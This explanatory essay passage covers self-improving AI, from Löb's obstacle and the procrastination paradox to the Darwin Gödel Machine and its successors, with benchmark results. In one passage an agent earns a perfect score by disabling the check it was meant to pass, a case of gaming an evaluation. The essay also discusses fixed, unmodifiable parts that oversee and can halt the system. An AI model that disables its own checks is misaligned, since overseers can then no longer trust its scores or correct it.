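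Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also found constructions in which the sequence never runs out. These require specially designed axioms that are hard to justify on other grounds. Trusting one's successors too much can also lead to a new kind of error, which Yudkowsky called the procrastination paradox. Suppose a program's goal is that someone presses a button eventually, and that it fully trusts its successors:

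1. The program considers leaving the button for its successor.
2. The successor acts only if it has proved that someone will press the button.
3. The program trusts such proofs, so it concludes that someone will press the button even if it doesn't.
4. It therefore leaves the button alone. Every successor reasons in the same way, and nobody ever presses it.

Another approach is to replace certainty with probability. In 2013 Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász proved that a reasoner can assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities, and that these can be accurate to within any margin, however small, but not exact. They proved that such an assignment exists but didn't give a practical way to compute one.

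A more practical solution is to keep one part of the program fixed. The successor can search for actions by any method, but it must submit a proof for each one to the original checker, which carries out the action only if the proof is correct. The program then doesn't have to rely on the successor's reasoning. The drawbacks are that the checker has to examine every action, and that neither program can replace the checker or adopt stronger axioms. Lenat's protected code in EURISKO was an informal version of the same compromise.

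Recently, artificial intelligence has greatly reduced the effort needed to produce long formal proofs. This could make it much easier to verify a new compiler or simplification procedure. Faster proof search does not remove Löb's obstacle, however, because a consistent program cannot prove from its own axioms that everything they prove is true.

### Tests instead of proofs

Zhang and colleagues dropped the requirement of proof. Their Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) is a collection of coding agents, each consisting of a language model and the code that tells it how to use tools and organize its work. The agents can rewrite this code but not the model. The system starts with one simple agent, which can run commands and edit files, and repeats the following steps:

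1. Choose an agent from the archive, favoring those with high scores and few descendants.
2. Have the agent examine records of its own performance on coding tasks and propose an improvement.
3. Have it make the improvement in a copy of its own code.
4. Test the new agent on coding tasks. Discard it if it no longer runs or can no longer edit code, and otherwise add it to the archive.

An agent can stay in the archive even if it scores worse than its parent, because its descendants may do better. In one run, the line of agents leading to the best one dropped in score twice before rising again. A program that kept only improvements would have abandoned that line.

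The main experiments ran for 80 rounds. On SWE-bench, a set of real problems from software projects, the first agent solved 20.0% of the tasks and the best agent solved 50.0%. On Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The improvements included more precise tools for editing files and a routine that tried several solutions and picked the best.

Picking the best of many agents on a small test exaggerates progress, since some will have been lucky. In the Polyglot run, on 50 tasks, the best score rose from 14.0% to 38.0%. On the full benchmark, the gain shrank from 24 points to 16.5. That was still substantial, as were some of the gains under new conditions. When Zhang and colleagues replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first agent solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench tasks and the best one 59.5%. The agent that had evolved on SWE-bench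 scored 28.9% on Polyglot, but the one that had evolved on Polyglot scored only 24.5% on SWE-bench.

The researchers also tested whether it mattered that the agents modified themselves. When the original agent made all the changes, progress soon leveled off. In another comparison, the system had no archive and always modified its latest version, so one bad change made later improvements harder. The full system did better than both. This supports the assumption that an agent that is better at coding is also better at rewriting itself, which is plausible because rewriting itself is a coding task. The assumption would be much weaker for an agent tested on medical advice, for example.

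A benchmark can't measure everything that matters about a change. In a separate experiment on reducing false reports of tool use, one agent got a perfect score by disabling the check instead of solving the problem, much as EURISKO's H59 had raised its own score without doing the work.

The DGM's agents cannot change how the system chooses parents or maintains the archive. Zhang and colleagues kept this part fixed to save computing power; a single run on SWE-bench took about two weeks. They also suggest that an unmodifiable part could evaluate the rest of a system and halt it if necessary.

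Later systems have changed how the search works and how much of it the agents can rewrite. The Huxley-Gödel Machine rates an agent partly by how well its descendants perform. If one agent solves 40% of its tasks and its descendants average 35%, while another solves 30% and its descendants average 45%, the system would tend to develop the second line further. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) reports a theorem behind this design, which states that under certain assumptions, knowing the true value of each line would be enough to simulate a Gödel machine. The system can only estimate that value from the descendants tested so far, and the theorem does not cover those estimates.

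The Red Queen Gödel Machine adds an agent that reviews the coding agent's work, providing extra guidance before the full test. The two agents evolve together. The review could make weaknesses easier to find, but if both agents came to miss the same ones, probably only the full test would reveal them. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its tools while working on a task and so has less opportunity to test a change before using it.

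*Hyperagents* (2026) goes furthest in the direction Doyle wanted. In the original DGM, people wrote the part that turns an agent's test records into instructions for the next change. In the new system, agents can rewrite that part too, and they can work on tasks other than coding. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) credits such systems with gains in several domains. These systems no longer depend on the assumption that better coding means better self-modification, because they can improve their method of self-modification directly.

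When an agent changes how it proposes and applies improvements, its earlier test scores become weaker evidence about the agents it will produce. The system can test each new agent, but those tests may miss a flaw in the agent's method of self-modification that causes trouble only several generations later.
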